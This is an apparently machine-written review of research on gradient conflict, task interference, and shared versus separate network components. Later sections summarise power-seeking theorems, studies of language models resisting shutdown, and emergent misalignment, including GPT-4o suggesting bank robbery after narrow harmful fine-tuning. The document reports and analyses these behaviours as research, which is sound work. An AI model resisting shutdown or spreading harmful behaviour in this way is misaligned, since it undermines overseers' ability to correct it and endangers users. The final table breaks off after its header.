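Most of the drop in the top row comes from logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%. The larger overlap between supervised updates seems to go with greater fragility. But training on the same subjects with the same method produced a gain when the data were mixed, so overlap alone could not have predicted the result. Zhu and colleagues also use "interference" to mean the size of an overlap regardless of its sign, even though a positive overlap can help.

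Their explanation for the difference starts with the rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, and each answer is scored relative to the group's average, so the scores sum to zero. Any part of the gradient that all the answers share therefore cancels. Suppose two answers have gradients (5, 1) and (5, −1) and scores of +1 and −1. Multiplying each gradient by its score and averaging the results gives (0, 1), so the shared 5 disappears. Supervised training on the first answer would use all of (5, 1).

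This limits the size of the inner product between two tasks' gradients, because what remains after the cancellation is usually small. It doesn't limit the cosine, since two very short gradients can still point in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the remaining parts are independent from task to task, which they need in order to conclude that the gradients are nearly at right angles.

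Nor does reinforcement learning always let tasks coexist, since Ding and colleagues' model lost mathematical ability under it.

Zhu and colleagues added together the weight changes from four separate runs of reinforcement learning, then left out one subject's changes at a time. The omitted subject lost 7.1 points on average, and the others gained 0.6. The original model already scored 82.0% on mathematics, compared with 86.4% for the combined model, so most of the ability was there before any of these changes. The results are therefore not direct evidence that the subjects use separate parts of the network. All four sets of changes may adjust a mechanism that the subjects share, and leaving out one set would remove only its adjustment.

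### The correlation of 0.71 in molecular data

Zhang and Cheng report the main exception to these weak results, a correlation of 0.71 between gradient similarity and the benefit of joint training. Gradient similarity therefore accounts for about half of the variation in that benefit between task pairs, far more than in the image studies.

The results may differ because the studies varied different things. Zhang and Cheng always trained on two toxicity tests at a time, with the same molecules for both, and averaged the benefit over the pair, so neither the number of tasks nor the source of the data could confound the comparison. Mueller and colleagues changed both which tasks were trained together and how many, *ForkMerge* changed the weight on a fixed set of auxiliary tasks, and Royer and colleagues mostly changed the training settings and the model. Gradients may help sort pairs of tasks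 by compatibility but be much less useful for predicting what happens to one task as conditions change. The quick drawings in DomainNet, an outlier in both conflict and performance, would fit that explanation.

Almost all the pairs had positive cosines, and Zhang and Cheng recommend a cut-off of 0.10 rather than zero. This cut-off avoided 77% of the harmful pairings and kept 85% of the helpful ones. The 66 pairs come from only 12 tests, so a single unusual test affects 11 of them. The reported significance level, below one in a hundred million, seems to have been calculated as if the pairs were independent, which would make it too low.

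This pattern doesn't always hold for molecular data. In the practitioner's experiments, the graph encoder had the higher average cosine during training, about 0.06, but adding 17 auxiliary tasks raised its error on the main task from 0.609 to 0.628. The other encoder's cosine was close to zero, but its error fell from 0.652 to 0.575. Many of the auxiliary measurements came from different sets of molecules, so the experiments arguably did not meet Zhang and Cheng's condition of enough shared data.

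### From performance to structure

Gradient conflict could predict performance poorly and still predict structure well, because a transfer score could not distinguish the arithmetic networks with one circuit from those with two.

Conflict could shape a network's structure and still not correlate with final performance. Suppose strong conflict leads training to give each task its own components, and this removes the harm. Pairs of tasks that had conflicted strongly would then finish no worse than pairs that had barely conflicted, and a study of final scores would find no correlation. The same would happen if training resolved the conflict with a unified computation, so the weak correlations are compatible with both outcomes.

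These studies undermine one argument for separate parts, which is that conflict implies lasting harm, and lasting harm implies that the tasks are so incompatible that a network must handle them separately. In most of these studies, conflict does not reliably predict lasting harm. Weight decay is the clearest counterexample, because it can oppose a task until the end of training and still improve the result. Weight decay has no inputs or outputs of its own, so its conflict with the task cannot reveal a second mechanism.

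## Whether interfering tasks end up merged or separated in the network

Researchers have looked inside networks that learned many languages, many short memory and decision tasks, or several kinds of reasoning. In some of these networks different tasks came to use the same neurons, while in others the tasks stayed largely separate. Few studies also measured interference in the same network, so much of the argument about what happens to interfering tasks depends on combining results from different models.

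### Languages that come to share neurons

A model that learns both Spanish and English could represent the concept of an earthquake twice, or represent it once and choose the language later. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied which of these happens in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual language model, using checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 400,000 of its training. For each of 200 concepts, they scored every neuron in the MLP blocks on how well its activity distinguished sentences that mention the concept from sentences that don't. They scored the neurons separately in each language, using translated sentences, and compared the 500 best neurons across languages.

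Early in training, the scores in different languages were only weakly related. By step 400,000, a typical pair of languages shared about one-sixth of their top 500 neurons, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. The shared neurons were mostly in layers 10 to 17 of the model's 24. Over the same period, the language of the text became harder to identify from activity in the early and middle layers.

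Riemenschneider and Frank then took the top neurons for a concept in Spanish, fixed their activity at the level typical of sentences about that concept, and let the model write from an empty prompt. At step 10,000, it wrote mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it wrote mostly in English but still about the concept, for example "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday." By then the neurons determined the topic but not the language. The model probably wrote in English because that is the most common language in its training data and nothing indicated another.

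This intervention shows that the neurons can produce a concept, but not that the model normally needs them. The merging was also partial, since five-sixths of the top neurons still differed between languages. Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the merging to compression, in which a model with limited capacity saves space by representing a concept once. But they saw the same trend in a version of BLOOM more than ten times as large, which should have less need to save space.

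Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a similar arrangement in models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that reproduces the outputs of a model's MLP blocks using a small number of active features at a time, which makes the computation easier to follow. For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues counted the text samples in which it was active and calculated the share p_l that came from each language l. They then computed the entropy

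H = −Σ p_l log p_l

and rescaled it to run from 0, for a feature that is active in only one language, to 1, for a feature that is equally active in all five. A feature divided equally between two languages would score 0.43. In the 12-layer models, average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The pattern was much the same whether English made up 90% of the training data, 20% or none of it. In a four-layer model, however, all layers had similar scores.

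In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints to find out when the shared middle layers form. Like Saphra, they argue that a finished model cannot show how its mechanisms arose. They tested the model on translating single words. After training on about 11 billion tokens (words or word fragments), it began to translate words that shared no tokens with their translations, which it could not have done by copying.

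Körner and colleagues then built hybrid models that combined the bottom and top layers of the final checkpoint with the middle layers of an earlier one. With middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the hybrid reached 90% of the final model's score. The middle layers were therefore almost ready by then, although the model's own translations didn't yet reflect it. This is good evidence about timing, but the final model translated only 32.1% of the words correctly, and swapping whole layers doesn't identify which neurons the languages share.

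### Interference between languages

None of these three studies measured how much the languages harmed each other during training. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, measured the harm in other models. They trained a small two-layer encoder, which learns to fill in missing words, on each of 83 languages and on every pair of them. Their score for the effect of language B on language A is

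(L_A − L_AB) / L_A

where L_A is the loss on A after training on A alone, and L_AB is the loss on A after training on both. If adding B raises A's loss from 2.0 to 2.2, the score is −0.1.

All but one of the 6,806 scores were negative, with Bosnian benefiting slightly from Croatian. The scores compare finished models, so they measure negative transfer, despite the name of the matrix. They may also exaggerate the harm. Every model trained for 10,000 steps, so a language in a bilingual model probably had only about half as many training examples as it had alone.

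The harm was often asymmetric. Welsh, for example, did little harm to other languages but was harmed more by them. Gradient conflict is symmetric, so it would not predict this asymmetry on its own, although some of it may come from dividing by each language's own loss. Languages with the same script harmed each other less than languages with different scripts. They presumably also had more word fragments in common, and so shared more weights in the embedding layer. Although conflict requires shared weights, more sharing seems to have gone with less harm here.

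Adding a second language also lowered the scores of larger, 24-layer encoders. One trained only on Greek scored 45.8% at identifying what a user wanted. The average score fell to 42.7% when Alastruey and colleagues added a language that was relatively harmless according to their matrix, and to 40.2% when they added a more harmful one.

Interference can also disappear by the end of training. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) varied the order in which they introduced languages to 3-billion-parameter models. One run began with English, added Arabic, Chinese and Russian after a quarter of training, and added the remaining languages halfway through. Each addition temporarily raised the loss on the earlier languages. The order changed the course of learning, but the average loss on non-English languages ended at about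 the same level in every run. English finished with a lower loss when training began with it, which Foroutan and colleagues attribute to the larger amount of English text in those runs.

They also found that adding languages barely hurt performance on English. With the amount of English fixed, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they gave rarer languages more weight, the loss rose only from 2.675 to 2.707.

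The evidence for interference and the evidence for shared neurons therefore come from different models. Alastruey and colleagues' matrix comes from two-layer encoders, and Harrasse and colleagues found no distinct shared region even with four layers, so the networks with the most widespread harm may have been too shallow to merge languages as deeper ones do. Foroutan and colleagues' models are closer in design to BLOOM, but the study reports their losses and test scores, not their neurons. Languages could plausibly interfere first and later come to share neurons, but none of these studies tracked both interference and neuron sharing in one model.

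### Recurrent networks that reuse dynamical motifs

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied tasks with opposed demands in smaller networks. These were recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves so that their state changes over time. In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction, waits, and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it has to respond in the opposite direction. A separate input indicates the task. Without that input, the best compromise would be to respond in no direction, much as with addition and subtraction in the network that could not use its flag.

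Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are states that a network stays in as long as its inputs don't change. During the waiting period, the network had a ring of approximate fixed points, known as a ring attractor. The position of its state on the ring stored a direction. To test whether both tasks used the same ring, they blended the two task inputs,

(1 − α) × MemoryAnti input + α × MemoryPro input

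and followed the fixed points as α rose from 0 to 1. The ring persisted throughout, which indicates that the tasks shared it. They differed earlier, when the stimulus arrived, because the task input then steered the network's state to a different place for each task. The ring stored the direction of the response, which MemoryAnti had already reversed. This closely resembles the one-circuit arithmetic network.

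Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable pieces of computation dynamical motifs. In networks trained on 15 tasks, several tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring attractor, and two that required remembering a category shared a pair of fixed points. A few tasks also had motifs of their own. Networks that were nearly ten times as large and had no noise still shared motifs, so merging does not require a shortage of capacity, at least when tasks are as similar as these.

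The networks also had parts that could be disabled without disrupting every task. Silencing one cluster of units harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another, which was most active in tasks with reversed responses, left the dynamics of the unreversed tasks almost unchanged. Each part served a step common to several tasks, so MemoryAnti shared some parts with other reversed tasks and some with MemoryPro.

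Driscoll and colleagues suggest that a network performs well only if motifs that might interfere occupy separate directions in the space of possible activity. When units could have only positive activity, these directions lined up with distinct groups of units. When units could also have negative activity, similar groupings existed, but each was spread across many units, so a search for task-specific units would have missed them.

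These experiments studied the finished computation more than the learning that produced it. A follow-up by Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, examines moments when a new motif forms. A bifurcation is a sudden change in a network's dynamics as its weights change gradually, such as one fixed point splitting into two. Near a bifurcation, a single direction of change in the network's activity can dominate learning. Let a_m measure how well the error on task m aligns with that direction, and let a be the sum of a_m over all tasks. The rate of change of the loss on task m is then approximately

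−c · a_m · a

where c is a positive number. If a_m is 3 for one task and −1 for another, a is 2. The first loss falls at a rate of 6c and the second rises at a rate of 2c. In this approximation, all the task gradients are multiples of a single vector, so any two nonzero gradients have a cosine of exactly +1 or −1. A researcher who measured the cosine at that moment would see complete agreement or complete conflict, whatever the tasks had in common at other times.

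Hazelden and Shea-Brown saw this kind of interference in a network that had to settle at a fixed point from some starting states and enter a repeating orbit from others. When it learned the fixed points, around step 8,800, the loss on the orbit task rose. The network took much longer to learn the orbit, but it eventually produced both behaviors, so the interference did not come from a lack of capacity. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* gave that explanation for conflict in very small networks. The formula usually predicted which losses would rise or fall, but it made some large errors where more than one direction mattered.

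In this network, two distinct patterns of activity appeared after the tasks interfered with each other. That looks more like separation than merging, although the two patterns may still depend on many of the same units.

Another follow-up, Hazelden's *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026), compares gradients and internal sharing most directly. Hazelden calculated how a small disturbance at one moment would spread through a 15-task network's later activity. Tasks known to share motifs tended to spread disturbances in similar ways and to have better-aligned gradients. But the link with gradient alignment was no longer distinctive once Hazelden controlled for a simpler measure, how much each unit's activity varies during each task. Hazelden therefore does not claim that these responses predict transfer or interference.

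The simpler measure also reflects which units the tasks use, so the result does not rule out a link between aligned gradients and shared units. It suggests that this network had such a link, but is not evidence that other networks would.

### Separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report the best evidence for separation in large models. They studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They estimated each neuron's importance as

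(activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer changes with the neuron's activity. This is a gradient with respect to activity, not weights, so it is a different quantity from a task gradient.

Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two tasks in the same domain therefore shared roughly 23% of their top neurons, compared with about 6% for tasks in different domains, so even closely related tasks mostly had different top neurons.

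Han and colleagues tested the importance of these neurons by replacing their activity with activity from the alternative problem. Replacing the activity of the top neurons for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9 percentage points, but in other domains by only 2.5 points. The size of the effect varied between domains.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Average drop in the same domain | Average drop in other domains |
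|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning dominates the overall average because it includes 20 of the 46 tasks and about two-thirds of the same-domain comparisons. Some of these tasks are also nearly the same, such as arithmetic written in digits and in words. Giving the four domains equal weight reduces the average same-domain drop to 19.1 points, which is still far more than the drop in other domains. The separation is therefore real, but it is weaker for social reasoning than the overall average suggests.

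The method may also miss components that all the domains share. A neuron with the same activity on both versions of a problem scores zero, even if the model could not solve either version without it. The social and physical problems were written in ordinary sentences, yet ablating the top language neurons barely affected performance on them. Probably those neurons were specific to contrasts such as singular and plural, and the method did not select much of the machinery for understanding sentences because it worked the same way on both versions. Han and colleagues therefore show that the domains have some separate parts, but not that they have separate systems from input to output.

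A comparison with GPT-2 tested whether tasks in the same domain might share neurons just because they use similar words. This older, much smaller model could not solve the reasoning tasks. It separated language from reasoning but not the kinds of reasoning from each other. The pattern in the larger models therefore seems to depend on their ability to do the tasks.

### Avoidance of interference or historical accident

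Han and colleagues suggest that models separate these domains to avoid interference. Brains may separate tasks partly to save energy, but a language model's training loss does not penalize it for activating more neurons. Han and colleagues identify two other pressures toward separation. The first arises while the model is running. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require reasoning about motives, physical evidence and logic at the same time, and the model has to keep the results from getting mixed up. The second is interference during learning, which is essentially premise 2 of the case for separate parts. They studied finished models and did not test either pressure.

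The main rival explanation is historical accident. *Pre-carved Niches* describes this as the view that the final division depends on noise in early training and could easily have turned out differently. Han and colleagues' results count against a strong version of this view, since the pattern of overlap between tasks was similar in all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. Noise may still determine which particular neurons each domain uses. But a similar division can also recur without interference causing it, for example if tasks with similar inputs tend to use the same neurons from the start.

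*Pre-carved Niches* found signs of such a starting bias. The experimenters trained Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model, from random weights. At every step, they estimated how important each neuron was to each of 14 tasks and listed the top 1% for each task. Two of the tasks involved matching words such as "this" and "these" to nouns, one with regular nouns like "dogs" and the other with irregular nouns like "men". Before training, these two tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, about 3.6 times the baseline for related grammar tasks. The weights were still random, so neither interference nor training history could have produced this overlap.

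The overlap then grew in two sudden jumps. In one run it rose by 6.7 percentage points at step 19 and by 15.4 at step 80, then stayed between 53% and 61%. The other run had similar jumps at slightly different times. The membership of the shared set changed much more than these totals show. In the first 85 steps of one run, 1,124 neurons entered and left the set at least three times.

A third task, which put an adjective between the two words, initially had little overlap with the others. The neurons shared by the first two tasks received 2.25 times as much total gradient as the third task's neurons, and this ratio rose to 2.73. Yet the weight updates and the weights themselves stayed about equal in size across the two groups. The optimizer, AdamW, explains much of this because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. A gradient that is consistently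 2.5 times as large therefore leads to a step of about the same size, so a large disparity in gradients may have little effect on how fast the weights change.

The clearest sign of conflict came from one of the two runs. As the set of shared neurons grew, agreement between the tasks' gradients in those neurons fell below the level in randomly chosen neurons, then recovered after some neurons left the set. This pattern would be expected if conflict drove neurons out of shared use. In the other run, the dips in agreement were only a third to a half as deep and never significantly below the random level, and no large group of neurons left the set. Both runs had the two jumps in overlap, so strong conflict was evidently not necessary for the sharing to develop.

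*Pre-carved Niches* goes too far in concluding that avoiding interference cannot be the origin of the division because part of the division exists before learning. The early overlap was between two grammar tasks, whereas Han and colleagues wanted to explain the separation between whole domains. The 410-million-parameter model never learned the physical reasoning tasks, and those tasks overlapped with each other barely more than with tasks in other domains. So the experiment could not show physical reasoning separating from the other domains, and interference might still contribute to that separation in larger models.

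The experiment is also limited to two runs of one small model, and the runs differed in numerical precision and possibly in other ways. It follows at most the first 165 steps of training, or about 350 million tokens, while Körner and colleagues' model needed about 11 billion tokens before it could translate words without copying any part of them. The results also depend on how the experimenters ranked neurons. Ranking by signed importance and ranking by absolute importance gave lists that overlapped by only 0.28 on Han and colleagues' scale, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.30.

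### Shared and separate layers in the same network

The multilingual models show that two tasks can share features in some layers of a network and use separate ones in others. Harrasse and colleagues found common features in the middle layers of their models and a small set of language-specific features in the last layers. By changing the activity of the language-specific features, they could suppress one output language and substitute another. Ablations might therefore suggest that French and German are merged if done in the middle layers, but separate if done near the output.

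A model can also share a mechanism across languages while keeping another skill partly separate. Copying a word and translating it conflict whenever the correct translation looks different from the original. Between 7 and 15 billion tokens of training, Körner and colleagues' model gave a copied word as its answer up to 56.3% of the time. Copying became less common as translation improved. In layers 0 to 2, they identified weights that encouraged copying. Halving these weights made the model copy less often and lowered translation accuracy by less than four points, mainly on words where copying gives the right answer. That loss is not trivial when the final accuracy is 32.1%, but the result suggests that the model can lose much of its tendency to copy and still translate most of the words it could before.

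Tasks that interfere during training can therefore end up either merged or separated. Foroutan and colleagues' models recovered from interference between languages, and models of a similar design develop shared middle layers. Hazelden and Shea-Brown's network also recovered from interference, but it learned two distinct motifs. In Han and colleagues' models the domains became partly separate, but nobody knows how much they had interfered during training. Knowing that two tasks interfered would not be enough to predict which layers, if any, they will share.

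## Whether positive transfer shows shared computation or shared drives

Tasks can help each other for many reasons, and the size of the benefit does not show which reason applies. For example, an agent may learn to find food faster after learning to find water. The faster learning alone does not show that the agent uses one mechanism for both tasks, or that it has one motive for both, such as staying alive.

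The table lists six explanations of positive transfer, from the least demanding to the most.

| Explanation | What one task gains from training on another |
|---|---|
| Regularization | A limit on how closely the network fits accidents of the data |
| Better-conditioned weights | Weights from which gradient descent makes faster progress |
| Shared perception | Features that detect things both tasks involve, such as walls |
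| Shared world model | Predictions of what each action will do |
| Shared planning | A search process that works for both goals |
| Shared drive | A disposition towards the same outcome under both goals |

Regularization doesn't require the tasks to have anything in common. Even weight decay, which isn't a task, can provide it.

### Keys and batteries

Suppose an agent needs 1,000 episodes, or complete attempts, to learn to fetch a red key from a maze. It spends 700 of them learning to see walls and 300 learning to recognize and reach the key. A second agent needs just as many to learn to fetch a blue key, so the two need 2,000 episodes altogether. A single agent trained on both goals has to learn about walls only once, so it needs 700 + 300 + 300 = 1,300.

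The saving would also appear in final scores if training were cut short. With a total of 1,300 episodes, two separate agents would get 650 each and would not have finished learning to see walls. Yet in the jointly trained agent, the two goals share only the ability to see walls, not a drive.

A shared drive can also exist without positive transfer. Imagine a robot that collects batteries whatever its goal, even when it has no use for them. It has two goals, which are to collect batteries and then either raise or lower a gate. Learning each goal separately takes 1,000 episodes, 600 for the batteries and 400 for the gate. Learning about batteries only once should reduce the total from 2,000 to 1,400. But until the robot learns to use the signal that indicates its goal, practice at raising the gate undoes practice at lowering it. If this adds 700 episodes, joint training takes 2,100, which is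 100 more than training separately.

The gradients could also conflict. If one weight controls battery collecting and another controls the gate, the task gradients might be (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both gradients move the battery weight in the same direction, but their inner product is 1 − 4 = −3. So positive transfer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared drive.

### Pretraining on random labels and abstract data

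Researchers often study transfer by pretraining a network on one task before training it on another. Two studies found transfer between tasks with little in common. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on 20,000 small pictures with random labels, so there were no real categories to learn. The network then learned a different set of 25,000 pictures faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random.

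Pretraining tends to enlarge a network's weights, and larger weights alone can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues scaled the weights back to their original size, and later training was still faster. They traced part of this benefit to the first layer, where the main directions of variation in the weights had aligned with those in small patches of the images. This alignment is a better starting point for almost any task on similar images.

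With a different initial scale and number of random classes, the same procedure slowed later learning because the later layers had become too specialized. In both cases, the pretrained networks finished with lower test accuracy on real labels. The faster case therefore counts as positive transfer by training speed but negative transfer by final test accuracy.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tried to separate shared perception from simpler benefits. They took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained it on new sets of pictures, after cutting each picture into blocks and shuffling the blocks. Smaller blocks destroy more of the recognizable shapes but keep the same pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the pretrained network's accuracy advantage over a network trained from scratch shrank as the blocks got smaller,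 which suggests that it was reusing visual features. On quick drawings, the advantage did not shrink in this way. The pretrained network also still learned faster when single pixels were shuffled, so its speed advantage did not depend on recognizing shapes.

Transfer in language models can depend on more than the scale of the weights. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences from simple algorithms, such as sorted lists and balanced brackets. A small amount of this data let models reach the usual loss on web text with 55% of the usual data. In smaller diagnostic experiments, shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but not their arrangement, sharply reduced accuracy.

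Parts of the pretrained network could also hurt performance on the new task. When a network was pretrained on copying sequences, transferring only its attention layers led to a memory test score 80 percentage points higher than transferring the whole network.

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, looked more closely at one abstract task. The model reads instructions to add items to a stack or remove them, then states what is left. Items are removed newest first from a stack and oldest first from a queue. After the instructions add A, add B, remove one item and add C, a stack contains A and C, while a queue contains B and C.

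A brief warm-up on the stack task raised a 135-million-parameter model's score by 3.9 points on questions that require several steps of reasoning, although the model was no better at predicting ordinary text. The gains came mostly from questions where each step depends on the answer to the previous one. Replacing the stack with a queue made the model worse at question answering than no warm-up, even though the two tasks look almost the same.

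This is good evidence that something more specific than better-conditioned weights carried over, perhaps a way of keeping track of intermediate results. But we can't tell from a score which component the stack task and the questions would have to share. Transfer was also much weaker when the stack data was mixed into language training than when it came first, and adding it afterwards gave no benefit. An experimenter who tried only joint training could have concluded that the tasks had little in common.

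### World models and planning

Agents that can pursue many goals provide evidence for the more demanding explanations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its choices must contain a model of its environment. The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. An experimenter could let the agent choose between opening the door more than five times in ten pulls and opening it at most five times, and make it commit to one goal with its first action. A competent agent's choice indicates whether the probability is above or below about a half. Asking again with other thresholds narrows the estimate.

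Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent (δ = 0) and at most about 0.14 for an agent that succeeds half as often as possible. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

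Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. Their main proof covers environments that the agent can fully observe, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

A world model could explain why learning one goal helps with another, since both keys are in the same maze. But Richens and colleagues note that their theorem does not show how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. The theorem also does not show that the network contains a single shared model. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it would recover the same probabilities from a network with one model and from a network with a separate table of good actions for each goal. The theorem does not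 constrain the agent's drives either, because the experimenter supplies the goals.

Evidence of planning has to come from inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where planning is valuable because a bad push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent's designers had not given it a planning procedure or a model of the game. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's internal activity which squares it would later step onto and from which direction, and others to predict where it would push the boxes.

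They then used the same patterns of activity to change the agent's plans. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the puzzle in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. When they tried to change a box's route instead, the success rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. The agent's plans also improved when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

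These interventions are strong evidence that the agent used internal plans. But every level had the same kind of goal, so they don't show that the planner would work for a different kind, as a goal-general optimizer would. They also don't show that the agent has a drive, because it can plan to cross a square without being generally disposed to visit such squares.

### Why many goals favour the same steps

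Agents with many different goals may gather resources or avoid being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposed explanation, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis into two claims. The first, "Goal Realization", is that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals. The second, "Goal Pursuit", is that many agents would be likely to pursue those things.

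Thorstad argues that Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization, because agents usually care about several things. Money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if they expected to get away with it.

In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that makes part of Bostrom's argument precise. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), it shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Shutting down gets the highest reward in only six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18.

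*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to agents that don't choose optimally. They only need to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing their goal can redirect their choices to different outcomes. In the example, an agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 would also stay on three-quarters of the time, averaged over the 24 assignments.

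This does not show that a trained network has a common motive. The 24 assignments describe 24 agents, each with its own reward function. The 18 that stay on do so to reach the outcome they most prefer, and none of them has to value staying on for itself. If a single network handled all 24 goals, the theorem would predict that it stays on in the same 18 cases whether it planned each time, had learned a separate habit for each goal, or had a shared drive.

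Trained policies also differ from optimal ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimize the reward they were trained on. Turner has since argued that trained policies generally don't optimize that reward. A 2023 extension by Krakovna and Kramar instead assumes that the agent learns some goal consistent with its training. *The Veto Variable* accepts the theorems but calls it "an open empirical question" whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage.

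*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives more support to Bostrom's thesis, defending versions of it under more general assumptions about goals. But it argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents can acquire absolute or nearly absolute power. Like the earlier theorems, it describes what agents would choose and doesn't identify the mechanism behind the choice.

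The same ambiguity affects tests in which language models try to avoid being shut down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that this behaviour can be a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit, and that changing the environment would change the incentive. If so, researchers could distinguish a plan from a drive by changing the test so that shutdown no longer affects the task. A model that avoids shutdown only to finish its task should then stop resisting.

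### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have found a shared internal cause for one kind of transfer, called emergent misalignment. Further training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

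One modest explanation for this striking transfer between subjects is that the model may represent the two requests similarly, so changing its answer to one also changes its answer to the other. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's activity, before any harmful training, to measure how far each test question was from the training examples. The greater the distance, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73.

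Wang and colleagues tested a more specific explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into separate features, to look for features that became more active after harmful training. One of these, which they called a "toxic persona", corresponded to a direction in the model's activity. Shifting the original GPT-4o's activity in that direction produced misaligned answers on many subjects, and shifting the harmfully trained models' activity in the opposite direction suppressed such answers. The same direction worked on models trained on different subjects, which is much better evidence of a shared cause than the transfer itself.

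Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a related set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. The directions came from differences in the model's activity when it processed the same text after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Blocking them throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so they may be necessary for learning the bad advice and not just for spreading it to other subjects.

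Nadaf also measured how closely the first training step on various texts aligned with a step that would increase misaligned answers. Harmless chat had a higher cosine (0.0233) than insecure code (0.0192), so ranking the texts by gradient alignment alone would have made the harmless chat look more dangerous. The measure was more useful for comparing different framings of the same text, where insecure code had a slightly stronger effect when nothing marked it as teaching material. Removing the directions from the weight gradient had no effect on misalignment, but blocking them in the model's activations prevented it.

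Different components could produce the same direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a smaller model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the attention heads in each copy by how strongly they pushed activity towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when the outputs of each copy's top five heads were replaced with those from the original model.

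| Harmful training | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
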